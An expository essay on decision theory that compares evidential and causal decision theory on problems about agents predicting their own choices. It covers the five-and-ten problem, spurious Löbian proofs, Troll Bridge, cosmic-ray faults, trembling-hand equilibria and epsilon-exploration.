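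Liu and Price admit that the thesis is false on some definitions of "credence" and "agent". For example, a phone could predict your breakfast order while you deliberate, and someone might count you and your phone as a single agent. Their version also permits credences that come from a tentative decision, and excludes only those based on treating yourself as an object of study. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, similarly states the thesis as a ban on *using* evidence about what you are likely to do, and thinks Hájek has overlooked its most plausible version. These narrower claims are easier to accept than Spohn's, but they don't guarantee that an agent never has a credence of zero in one of its options, because a tentative decision can become a firm one.

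### Actions of probability zero

If the full thesis is true, a deliberating agent never gives an option a credence of zero, because it never gives an option any credence. This is as true of a completely determined agent as of one subject to physical noise, so avoiding the problem doesn't depend on noise. But the thesis creates another problem for evidential decision theorists, because Jeffrey's formula divides by the agent's credence in the act, and the agent has no such credence.

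Rabinowicz suggests treating the credence in an outcome given an act as basic, instead of calculating it by dividing one credence by another. EDT can then do without probabilities for acts, and its values may be defined even for an act that the agent is certain it won't perform. Hájek, who rejects the thesis, also prefers basic conditional probabilities. This repair doesn't need noise either, but it leaves open which conditional credences an agent should have given an act it has ruled out.

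Levi concludes, more radically, that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. Descriptions of it often state how likely the agent is to take one box *given the prediction*. To work out how likely the prediction is given the act, the agent needs an unconditional credence in the prediction, and this implies a credence about its own choice. The objection is weaker when the problem states the reliability for each act directly, as the calculation with r = 0.95 did. Spohn has since changed his own position. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, he uses models that include how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause its act, and argues that causal decision theorists should take one box.

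The bets on the past remain a problem whether or not an agent can have credences about her own decision. In the deterministic bet, EDT uses only Suzie's credences given each act, which she can have without a credence about what she will do. CDT uses her unconditional credence about the past. Spohn and Levi would forbid that credence, but CDT recommends the same act whatever its value.

If the thesis is false, an agent can assign zero credence to an option, and whether it does depends on what it believes about itself. Hájek observes that a rational agent needn't be certain that it is rational, or that it will still be rational when it chooses. A small doubt about this makes the denominator positive, and an agent whose choices are determined can have that doubt as easily as any other agent.

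### Why a deterministic agent may be unable to foresee its choice

An agent that tries to predict its own action may fail. Suppose a machine with two buttons is programmed to read a forecast of which button it will press and then press the other one. Somebody who knows the program can work out in advance how the machine will respond to either forecast, but no forecast shown to the machine can be correct.

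Forecasting a probability doesn't help if the machine presses right whenever the forecast gives "left" a probability of at least one half, and presses left otherwise. The true probability of "left" is then either 0 or 1, and never matches the forecast. A machine that randomises can be easier to forecast. If its chance of pressing left is 1 − q when it is told that the chance is q, then a forecast of one half is correct.

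Philosophers used cases like this to argue that determinism doesn't make an agent's future knowable to the agent. Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a calculating machine could not predict all of its own future states, even under classical physics. In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), Donald MacKay considered a scientist who can deduce a person's choice from the state of their brain. If the person came to believe the prediction, that would change the brain state it was based on, so the prediction might no longer be correct. The scientist could try to allow for this change, but the new prediction would describe what happens if the person believes it, and the person could still disbelieve it without making a mistake.

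*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) compares the puzzle to the halting problem in computer science, which is to write a program that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a second program that applies the checker to its own code and does the opposite of the result, running forever if the result is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The result would be wrong either way, so no such checker exists. The essay also argues, against the spirit of Joyce's remark about fallacies, that an agent's earlier beliefs about how it will act can properly influence its decision, even if the agent then mispredicts its own action or acts against its preferences.

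The same trick limits how quickly a program can compute its own output in advance. If every program could contain a routine that reported its final output before the rest had run, a programmer could make the rest return the opposite, and the report would be wrong. So no general shortcut exists. In *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012), the physicist Seth Lloyd used results of this kind to argue that a decider generally can't learn its decision any faster than by going through the process of deciding.

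Some programs, however, are easy to predict. A program that counts to a billion and then prints "left" could store at the start the fact that it will print "left". Similarly, a person who prefers $10 to $5 can foresee taking the $10. The limits on self-prediction therefore explain why a deterministic agent can be uncertain about a hard decision, but they don't guarantee uncertainty about an easy one such as the five-and-ten problem.

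### Deliberation as shifting credence

Some agents act against their own forecasts because of the payoffs. In a well-known example, a man learns that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting for him in the predicted city. The prediction is 90% reliable. If his credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.7, his credence that Death is waiting there is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so CDT favours Damascus. As he leans towards Damascus, he becomes more confident that Death is there, and Aleppo starts to look better.

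Skyrms treats deliberation as a process of this kind. As Hájek describes the model, the agent calculates the expected utility of each option, raises its credence in those that do better than its current state of indecision, and calculates again. The man's credence settles at 0.5, where the two cities look equally good. He is still uncertain when he finishes deliberating, although nothing in the example is physically random. Frank Arntzenius, who builds on Skyrms's work, calls this end state a mixed decision.

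In Newcomb's problem the credence moves in one direction. Ellery Eells hoped that deliberation would lead evidential decision theorists to take both boxes. He argued, as Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, that whatever led the predictor to foresee the choice must also have influenced the agent, and that in a rational agent it does so through beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows its own beliefs and desires, which Eells called a "metatickle", its act gives it no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT agrees with CDT. Jeffrey added that the agent's credences at the end of deliberation are the ones that matter.

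Becoming nearly certain is not enough to bring this about. Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable, whichever act the agent takes, and the agent never learns enough about itself to remove that correlation. As it follows CDT towards taking both boxes, the values change like this:

| Credence in taking one box | CDT: one box | CDT: both boxes | EDT: one box | EDT: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
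| 0.01 | $108,000 | $109,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.000001 | $100,001 | $101,001 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0 | $100,000 | $101,000 | undefined | $101,000 |

When the agent expects to take both boxes, the theories come to agree on the value of doing so, because the agent learns almost nothing new by supposing that it will. They still differ by about $800,000 on the value of the act it has nearly ruled out. A credence of one in a million in that act keeps its EDT value defined but does not reduce the disagreement, which is consistent with Skyrms's proof that the theories need not converge.

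Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions and finds models in which deliberation reconciles EDT and CDT more widely. In these models, the theories still conflict only when the agent expects that it may fail to carry out its choice. This poses a difficulty for the argument from noise, because expecting such failures would then help to preserve the conflict.

### What other people can foresee

An agent's ignorance of its own decision doesn't prevent others from predicting it. Spohn and Levi restrict their thesis to the deliberating agent, and Liu and Price's transparency has no effect on an observer. The computational limits also apply only to an agent predicting itself. If a program takes ten seconds to choose, a computer a hundred times faster can run a copy and have the answer in a tenth of a second.

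A predictor can also correctly predict an agent set on defying forecasts if it keeps the forecast secret. In Newcomb's problem the opaque box hides the forecast, since the agent can't see whether the million is there until it has chosen. If both boxes were transparent, a defiant agent could take both whenever it saw the million and only one whenever it didn't, and the predictor would always be wrong.

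A predictor doesn't need to understand how the agent thinks. If the agent is a deterministic program, someone who ran it on the same inputs yesterday and recorded its choice knows what it will choose today, however uncertain it is while it deliberates.

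## Judging an option you would take only through a malfunction

A program that can read its own source code may be able to prove in advance which action it will take, without any outside predictor. If the program is certain that it will take the $5 bill in the five-and-ten problem, the value EDT assigns to taking the $10 bill is undefined, because the formula divides by the probability of taking that bill, which is zero.

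What the agent does next depends on how its programmer handled the error. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* points out that the program might fill the gap with an arbitrary number. If the number is low, the agent takes the $5, as it was certain it would. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) find the same pattern in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent that is certain of its choice, whether one box or both, makes that choice because it cannot evaluate the alternative.

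Any non-zero credence in taking the $10 removes the error. But premise 4 of the argument from noise is that the theories give sensible advice once there is noise in an agent's actions. For that to be true, the value the agent then calculates must also be reasonable.

### A proof that the $10 is worthless

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a version of the five-and-ten problem without probabilities. It involves two short programs, an agent and a "universe", which can refer to each other's code. The universe copies the agent's output, and its own output is the agent's payoff. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form:

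"If the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs x, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs y."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a sentence in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though we would expect the search to fail because $10 is worth more.

Part of the explanation is that, in formal logic, a sentence of the form "if P, then Q" counts as true whenever P is false. For example, "if Paris is in Spain, then 2 + 2 = 5" counts as true.

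It also depends on Löb's theorem, which is about what a formal system of mathematics can prove. Suppose the system can prove that if a sentence S has a proof in the system, then S is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove S itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove such a conditional for every sentence, though we might expect a good system to do so. Proving it for "0 = 1", for example, would amount to proving that the system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

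Now let S be the sentence of this form in which x is 5 and y is 0. In other words, taking the $5 gets the agent $5, and taking the $10 gets it nothing. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose S has a proof. The agent will find it if it searches for long enough.
2. Since x is greater than y in S, the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe copies the agent and outputs 5, which makes the first half of S true.
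4. The agent doesn't output 10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if S has a proof, S is true.
6. The agent's proof system can carry out all of this reasoning, because it has the code of both programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has limited time and memory. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with such limits, so the problem doesn't depend on assuming an infinitely powerful computer.

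Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no logical mistake, and S is true, because the agent never takes the $10. The mistake is to use S to predict what would happen if it did take the $10. The agent could also prove "if I output 10, the universe outputs 10", but its program ignores that sentence because the sentence doesn't favour the $5. A longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the spurious proof.

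Demski and Garrabrant admit that the program is biased towards the $5, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. A fairer agent would search for any proof about what both actions lead to, then take the better action according to the first proof it found. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10 in this simple universe, because it is easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. But if the universe behaved the same way and had much more complicated code, a genuine proof would have to work through all that code. A spurious proof could bypass the code and stay short, so the agent might find it first.

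Proofs about untaken actions can also make an action look too good. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a procedure that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and picks the first action that it can prove leads to the current one. The paper applies this procedure to a program that always outputs "low", in a game that pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". The procedure can prove that the program doesn't output "medium". It can therefore prove that if the program outputs "medium", the program gets 3, so the procedure may pick "medium" as the best choice.

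### Whether a little uncertainty helps

Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent's uncertainty about its own action often doesn't solve the problem. They are addressing the natural response that no real agent could be so sure of what it will do. A computer may know its source code perfectly, but it can't know that its hardware will run the code without a fault.

One reason is that the agent may still have the spurious proof for the situation it thinks most likely. Suppose an agent is 95% confident that it is in the five-and-ten problem, and gives a 5% chance to some other situation where taking the $10 would really get it $10. It weights what it can prove about each situation by its credence in that situation. If it has a spurious proof that taking the $10 would get it $0 in the five-and-ten problem, it values taking the $10 at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = $0.50, and taking the $5 at $5. It would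 choose the $10 only if its credence in the other situation were more than 50%.

EDT doesn't average the two situations in this way. If the agent is certain that it takes the $5 in the 95% case, supposing that it takes the $10 rules that case out. EDT then assigns all the probability to the other case, so the value of taking the $10 depends entirely on what the agent believes about that case.

Another idea is to program the agent to take any action it becomes certain it won't take, so that it can't be certain what it will do. Forum writers call this the chicken rule. It blocks the usual spurious proofs, because an agent that proved it wouldn't take the $10 would immediately take it. Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where an agent with this rule still goes wrong, even though it uses probabilities.

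The agent wants to cross a bridge, which is worth 10 to it. Staying on its own side is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, only if the agent crosses for a bad reason, namely because its credence in crossing was zero and the chicken rule took over. The agent gives full credence to anything it can prove, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected value. As long as its logic is consistent, the chicken rule never takes effect, and crossing would be safe. But the agent can reason like this:

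1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that I cross.
2. Then I must have valued crossing at −10, which is worse than 0, so I can't have crossed because it looked better.
3. So I crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blew up the bridge.
4. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10.

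The agent therefore stays where it is. It is certain that crossing would mean an explosion, so it would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. It does not weigh a small risk that its own logic is faulty against a gain of 10, as we might expect it to. One commenter thought this reasoning was quite sane, since an agent that can prove its own consistency really is inconsistent. That argument is more persuasive for an agent that acts only on proofs than for one that is supposed to balance risks.

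### The damaged circuit

Demski and Garrabrant also argue that making a value well defined doesn't make it reasonable. In their example, an agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It reasons that it would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that it would then be insane, with many other bad consequences. They say something has gone wrong if this reasoning is why the agent goes left every time.

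Suppose going left is worth 5, and going right is worth 10 if the agent chooses it soundly. In fact, the agent goes right only because of a fault, which happens with probability one in a million and leaves the agent with −100 in total.

| Situation | Credence | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, agent goes left | 0.999999 | 5 |
| Fault, agent goes right | 0.000001 | −100 |
| No fault, agent goes right | 0 | 10 |

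To evaluate going right under EDT, we need the agent's credence that there is a fault, given that it goes right:

Cr(fault | right) = 0.000001 / 0.000001 = 1

Value of going right = 1 × (−100) + 0 × 10 = −100

Going left is worth 5, so EDT recommends going left. The rarity of the fault makes no difference, because if its probability is ε, the credence is ε/ε, which is 1 whether ε is one in ten or one in a trillion. The same cancellation gave the right answer about the drawer with $10 in it, where any non-zero chance of opening the drawer was enough, but here it gives the wrong answer for every ε above zero.

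The agent never corrects itself, because its beliefs are accurate. In ten million choices it goes right about ten times, and each time it gets −100, as it expected. It never experiences going right without a malfunction, so it earns about 5 per choice when it could have earned about 10.

Yudkowsky and Soares present a similar case, the Cosmic Ray Problem, as an answer to people who defend EDT by saying that there is always some noise. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done, and if it learns that this has happened, it has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. EDT's advice depends on what the agent usually does:

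| | Value of taking $1 | Value of taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that almost always takes $1 | $1 | −$900 |
| Agent that almost always takes $100 | −$999 | $100 |

Under EDT, each agent should keep doing what it already does, even though one ends up with a hundred times as much money as the other. Soares and Fallenstein had already described an agent that would pay a significant sum to be reset if it found itself taking the better action. They conclude that the undefined value was never the main difficulty. When we suppose that an agent takes an unusual action, we also suppose whatever would actually have caused it to do so, and that cause may have nothing to do with whether the action is good.

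A comment under *Troll Bridge* illustrates the mistake with chess. A player should judge a move by what would follow from it, not by reasoning that they would have to be insane to play it and that an insane player would go on to play terribly. Otherwise they might avoid a move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because they avoid it. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* similarly says that an agent shouldn't judge a choice by what it could infer from having made it, and that uncertainty doesn't help much.

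### How much sound choice it would take

The value of going right depends on what kind of noise the agent has, and much less on how much. Let f be the probability that a fault sends it right, and s the probability that it goes right soundly. Then under EDT:

Value of going right = (10s − 100f) / (s + f)

This is greater than 5, the value of going left, when s is more than 21 times f.

| Probability of a fault (f) | Probability of going right soundly (s) | Value of going right |
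|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0 | −100 |
| 1 in a million | 0 | −100 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | −45 |
| 1 in a million | 21 in a million | 5 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 in a million | about 9.9 |
| 0 | 1 in a trillion | 10 |

The forum commenter who suggested adding noise and letting it shrink to zero worried that the answer might depend on how one added the noise. In this example it does. As f and s both shrink to zero, the value of going right can approach any number between −100 and 10, depending on their ratio.

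This is a serious problem for the argument from noise, because the noise supposedly present in every real agent consists largely of faults. The usual examples are cosmic rays that flip bits and neurons that misfire. If an agent could act differently only because of such a fault, then supposing that it acts differently means supposing that a fault has occurred. Many faults are harmless, though. If a flipped bit sent the agent right and did no other damage, going right would be worth 10 and EDT would recommend it.

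### Three defences of EDT

An evidential decision theorist might say that the agent should evaluate its decisions rather than its movements, since a fault that moves its body the wrong way isn't a choice. This helps if the fault occurs after the decision and the agent has some credence that it will soundly decide to go right. But in Demski and Garrabrant's example, the cosmic ray damages the circuits that make the decision. If the agent would decide to go right only after such damage, deciding to go right also has a value of −100.

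The agent could instead check its circuits before choosing. If the check is perfect and finds no fault, the agent knows that it is sound. Since it goes right only when faulty, its credence that it will go right is zero, and the value of going right is 0/0 again. If the check occasionally misses a fault, the agent keeps a tiny credence that it will go right, all of it from faults the check would miss, so the value is still −100.

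A third defence is that no sensible agent would get into this position. The trouble starts with an agent that is already almost certain, for no good reason, that it will go left. Demski and Garrabrant agree that it is hard to imagine a person in this position. Someone who knows that they will take $10 may well think that they would have to be blind to take $5 instead. That prediction is absurd but harmless, because it leads them to take the $10. A formal agent can make the same sort of prediction about taking the $10, and so fail to work out that it should take it. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to have this trouble in practice. They use it to argue that nobody yet understands what people are doing when they get such choices right.

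This defence shows that the example is unusual, but it doesn't vindicate EDT's recommendation. A decision theory is supposed to determine what an agent should do given its credences, and here the credences are correct. An evidential decision theorist who replies that the agent should have started with different credences has to explain which ones, without first using some other method to work out that going right is better.

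### What CDT imagines instead

CDT gives good advice about the damaged circuit. The agent can't affect whether a cosmic ray has struck, so its credence in a fault stays at one in a million whichever way it supposes that it goes. If a fault costs it 100 on either path, the values are:

Going right: 0.999999 × 10 + 0.000001 × (−100) ≈ 9.9999

Going left: 0.999999 × 5 + 0.000001 × (−100) ≈ 4.9999

CDT also never divides by the probability of an action, so it can evaluate going right even though the agent is certain it will go left. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, the agent represents the world as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate going right, it cuts the arrows leading into the action, sets the action to "right", and works out the effects.

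In the world that CDT imagines, the agent's circuits work properly and compute that it should go left, but it goes right anyway. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes this as a magical intervention that throws away the output of the agent's algorithm, and warns that breaking a physical law could have important effects besides changing the action. CDT gives sensible advice here by ignoring any such effects.

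CDT can also choose badly because it ignores how an action comes about. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. Suppose that going right has a payoff of 10 but requires a long calculation, with a 10% chance of burning out the agent's processor for a payoff of −100 instead. Agents that go right average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, so they would do better to go left for 5. But if the graph treats the calculation as a cause of the action, CDT cuts the connection between them. It then uses the same probability of overheating for both paths and recommends going right. The natural remedy is to count the calculation as part of what the agent chooses. Soares and Fallenstein think a graph could probably capture cases like this, but they say it isn't obvious how.

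Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT preserves too many of the correlations between an agent's action and the world, while CDT preserves too few. They propose functional decision theory, in which the agent imagines that its decision procedure, considered as a mathematical function, has a different output. An agent following this theory takes the $100 in the Cosmic Ray Problem, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the prediction depends on the same function. But the agent needs to know what else would be different if the function had a different output, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe working this out as perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

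None of this supports premise 4. CDT gives good advice about the damaged circuit, but that advice doesn't depend on noise. If faults were impossible, CDT would value going right at 10 and going left at 5, and would recommend the same action.

### Why the plain case corrects itself

Taylor offers the best reply on behalf of EDT. In the plain five-and-ten problem, an agent that is certain it will take the $5 is in equilibrium, because its belief and its action support each other. But this equilibrium is "extremely unstable". If the agent has a credence of one in a billion that it will take the $10, EDT values taking the $10 at exactly $10. The agent then takes the $10, and its belief that it would take the $5 turns out to be false.

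The good equilibrium remains stable under the same noise. An agent that is certain it will take the $10 may have an absurd estimate of what would happen if it took the $5. A tiny credence in taking the $5 corrects the estimate to $5, and the agent still takes the $10. So premise 4 is right about noise in this case. Taylor uses the difference between the two equilibria to design a version of EDT that always takes the $10.

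The reply works because a $10 bill is worth $10 however the agent came to take it, but what the agent gets by going right depends on why it went right. If a disturbance makes faults more common, the value of going right stays at −100. If it instead gives the agent some chance of going right soundly, the value rises, but the agent still goes left unless that chance is more than 21 times the chance of a fault. With a fault rate of one in a million, the chance of going right soundly would have to be more than about one in 48,000.

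If the hardware were perfect, a one-in-a-trillion chance of soundly choosing to go right would be enough to correct the agent. The possibility of a harmful fault makes the bad equilibrium stable, so physical noise makes EDT's advice harder to correct in this case.

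## Adding random actions on purpose and letting them become rare

If an agent's natural noise consists mostly of faults, its designer can add a better kind by making the agent occasionally take each action at random. The designer can then work out what the agent should do and see how the answer changes as the random actions become rarer. This is the strongest form of the argument from noise because it doesn't depend on physics. The noise is only a tool for evaluating actions the agent would otherwise never take, so it can help even an agent whose hardware never fails.

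### Trembling hands

Game theorists have used this tool since the 1970s. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. But a strategy also includes plans for situations that never arise, and these plans can be absurd because they don't affect anyone's payoff.

Suppose a chain store has the only shop in a town and a rival is thinking of opening another. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war.

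| | Chain would share the market | Chain would start a price war |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | rival 1, chain 3 | rival 1, chain 3 |
| Rival enters | rival 2, chain 2 | rival 0, chain 0 |

In the sensible equilibrium, the rival enters and the chain shares. In another, the chain plans a price war and the rival stays out. The plan costs the chain nothing if the rival stays out, but the chain would regret it if the rival entered.

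Reinhard Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) excludes equilibria like this by letting players make mistakes. As van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains, each player has a small probability ε of "momentary insanity" whenever they have to move. Some unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the action, and gives every available action c a probability σ(c) above zero. If the player intends to take c with probability s(c), the actual probability is

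(1 − ε) × s(c) + ε × σ(c)

An equilibrium is "trembling-hand perfect" if it is the limit of equilibria in games with such mistakes, as the mistakes become rarer. If the rival means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability δ, a plan to share is worth 3 − δ to the chain, and a plan to start a price war is worth 3 − 3δ. Sharing is better for every δ above zero, so the price-war equilibrium isn't perfect. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided the players never forget what they have seen and done.

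However, an equilibrium passes Selten's test if it survives at least one pattern of vanishing mistakes. Suppose the rival could also open a shop so badly run that it loses 4 whatever the chain does. Against this shop, the chain gets 1 from a price war and 0 from sharing. The rival would never choose to open it, but might do so by mistake. If mistakes lead to this shop more than twice as often as to a sensible one, the chain does better to plan a price war. Adding the badly run shop as an option therefore makes the price-war equilibrium perfect.

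Game theorists have responded by restricting how likely different mistakes can be. Van Damme describes a proposal by John Harsanyi and Selten that makes all mistakes equally likely, and one by Roger Myerson that makes mistakes much less likely when they are worse for the player. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* strengthens Myerson's rule so that a mistake that doesn't lower the payoff of the player making it is more likely than any mistake that does, even one by a different player.

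They also disagree about whether players should allow for their own mistakes, the kind that matter in the determinism puzzles. In one of van Damme's examples, a player can make the next move or leave it to a partner, and gets 1 if the move is right and 0 if it is wrong. A player who is more likely than the partner to make a mistake has a reason to let the partner move. Van Damme proposed a definition on which players consider only other people's mistakes. Blume and Meier object in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (2019) that if mistakes are possible, a player has no reason to risk making one later when they could secure their favourite result now.

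### Beliefs as limits of other beliefs

Taylor applies a similar idea to a single agent in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. The agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that compares the agent's chances of success given each of two actions, and takes the action the oracle ranks higher. The oracle's answers therefore help determine the facts they are about, and Taylor requires the answers to be correct in the world that results.

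This requirement alone doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. If the oracle always favours the $5, the agent never takes the $10. The agent's chance of success given that it takes the $10 is then undefined, so no answer the oracle gives about that chance counts as incorrect.

Taylor therefore adds a second requirement. The probabilities of the oracle's answers must be the limit of a sequence of probabilities that give every possible set of answers some chance. The proof that the agent takes the $10 goes roughly as follows:

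1. At each stage of the sequence, the oracle has some chance of favouring each bill, so the agent sometimes takes the $5 and sometimes the $10.
2. Both chances of success are now defined. Taylor counts taking the $10 as success, so they are 1 for the $10 and 0 for the $5.
3. The correct answer at that stage is therefore to favour the $10, however rarely the agent takes it.
4. This is true at every stage, so it is also true in the limit.

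Taylor also proves that probabilities meeting both requirements always exist. The resulting agent never acts at random, and its probability of taking the $5 is exactly zero. The random actions occur only in the sequence that defines its beliefs. So this solution doesn't rely on the premise that every real agent has some chance of acting otherwise.

The proof guarantees that the agent can evaluate every action, but not that it behaves sensibly in the rare cases on which those evaluations depend. A comment on *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* describes a failure with three actions. Taylor handles extra actions by splitting the agent into parts. In the comment's example, the first part can take a payoff of 0 or pass control to the second, which can take 0.5 or 1. The two parts can settle into a pattern where the first passes control and the second takes only 0.5.

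Suppose that at some stage of the sequence the second part is set to take 1 only ten times in ten million, and that in nine of those ten cases the first part has already taken 0. The second part then values taking 1 at only 0.1, less than 0.5. The ten cases can become as rare as we like without changing the nine-to-one ratio. In effect, the second part gives in to an irrational threat that the first part has no chance of carrying out.

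### Tremors and faults

The same dependence on ratios affects the agent with the damaged circuit, for which going left is worth 5. If only random disturbances send it right, harmless tremors (worth 10) must be more than 21 times as common as faults (worth −100) for EDT to recommend going right. Both can become as rare as we like, but the limit depends on how they do so:

| Probability of a tremor | Probability of a fault | Value of going right as ε approaches 0 | EDT's advice |
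|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε² | 10 | right |
| 22ε | ε | about 5.2 | right |
| 20ε | ε | about 4.8 | left |
| ε | ε | −45 | left |
| ε² | ε | −100 | left |

If ε is one in a trillion, the advice depends on whether the probability of a tremor is 20 or 22 in a trillion. Nobody could measure that difference, and it is hard to believe that it should matter to an agent that will almost certainly never experience a tremor.

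The game theorists' restrictions would determine the limit, but different restrictions give different limits. If both disturbances are equally likely, the agent should go left. If more harmful disturbances become rare much faster, as Myerson proposed, it should go right. Myerson's proposal is plausible for people who take more care when more is at stake, but cosmic rays don't become rarer when they would do more damage.

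A designer could instead add enough harmless noise to outweigh the faults. Suppose faults have a probability of one in a million, and the designer makes the agent go right at random one time in a hundred. Going right is now worth about 9.99 under EDT, so the agent starts going right deliberately. The designer can then remove the random actions, because nearly all the agent's right turns are now free of faults and the agent continues to value them at about 10. But if the random right turns had never been more common than 21 in a million, the agent would have kept going left.

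### Exploration the agent cannot foresee

Epsilon-exploration is a technique from computer science in which a program takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. It is common in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Suppose one lever always pays 5, and another pays 0 or 20 with equal probability. If the second lever pays 0 on the first try, a program that always picks the lever with the higher average payout so far will never try it again. If the program instead picks a lever at random in 2% of rounds, it will try the second lever about once every hundred rounds and eventually learn that it pays 10 on average.

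Adding random actions works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore, as *Embedded Agency* explains. Suppose a light comes on before each random action in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can learn that taking the $10 gets it $10 when the light is on. But it may treat having the light off as a different situation, in which it still never takes the $10.

The forum post *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes an agent that receives an observation from which it can infer whether it will explore. If the agent ignores the observation, it can evaluate every action, but it loses any other information the observation contains about the world. If it uses the observation, some actions have probability zero again.

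A designer can keep exploration unpredictable by making the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too confident about what it will do. *Troll Bridge* moves in small steps from the chicken rule to epsilon-exploration. The successive rules have the agent take an action if it has proved that it won't, if its credence that it will is zero, if that credence is below ε, or if a random device selects the action, which happens with probability ε. The last two rules are very similar, because an agent can use its own probabilities as a source of randomness.

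### A single theft and a policy of theft

Even unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent, because an action may have different results when taken at random than when taken as a regular policy. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* notes that exploration fails when a predictor can't tell that the agent is exploring. For example, suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor that always knows its usual choice but can't foresee its random exceptions:

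| Agent's usual choice | Usual payoff | Payoff when it tries the other choice at random |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $0 |
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Whatever the agent usually does, its experience suggests that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. So it learns to take both boxes and then gets $1,000 in nearly every round, though a policy of taking one box would get it $1,000,000. A causal decision theorist could say it has learned the right lesson. Choosing at random breaks the connection between the action and whatever the predictor relied on, much as a CDT agent does in imagination when it evaluates an action. But exploration here teaches an EDT agent to act like a CDT agent, so it isn't a neutral way to make both theories' values well defined.

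*Embedded Agency* gives an example that is harder to defend. An agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone too honest to steal, and either judges character very well or can read the agent's source code. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, or might not think it worth punishing. But if the agent normally stole, the interviewer would see that it was untrustworthy.

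Suppose an honest guard earns $200 a day and a theft brings in another $1,000. An agent that steals at random once in a thousand days will find that it makes $1,200 on days it steals and $200 on other days. If it concludes that it should steal every day, it won't get the job and will earn nothing. Making the thefts rarer doesn't correct the mistake, because each one still brings in $1,000. The agent's records are accurate, but they only cover occasional theft by a guard the interviewer considers honest.

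Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent that learns from exploration sometimes gets the consequences of its alternatives wrong, and that an agent that doesn't has no guarantee of learning them. The rare cases make a bad policy look profitable here, whereas they made a good action look terrible in the damaged circuit.

### Exploring a troll's bridge

Demski's troll bridge is also a problem for exploration. In this problem, crossing is worth 10, staying put is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10. In the version with the chicken rule, the agent proves that crossing would lead to an explosion. *Troll Bridge* argues that an agent facing the bridge repeatedly can't learn that it is safe by crossing at random, because the troll's general rule is to blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses for a bad reason, and a random choice counts as one. The agent's proof then needs only a small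 change. If it crossed despite having proved that crossing leads to −10, it must have been exploring or following the chicken rule, and either way the troll would blow up the bridge.

The agent therefore still becomes certain that crossing leads to −10. It then crosses only when exploring, and each crossing ends in an explosion, so its experience confirms the proof. Demski also considers a learner that uses logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. This agent might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, then discover the proof and stop.

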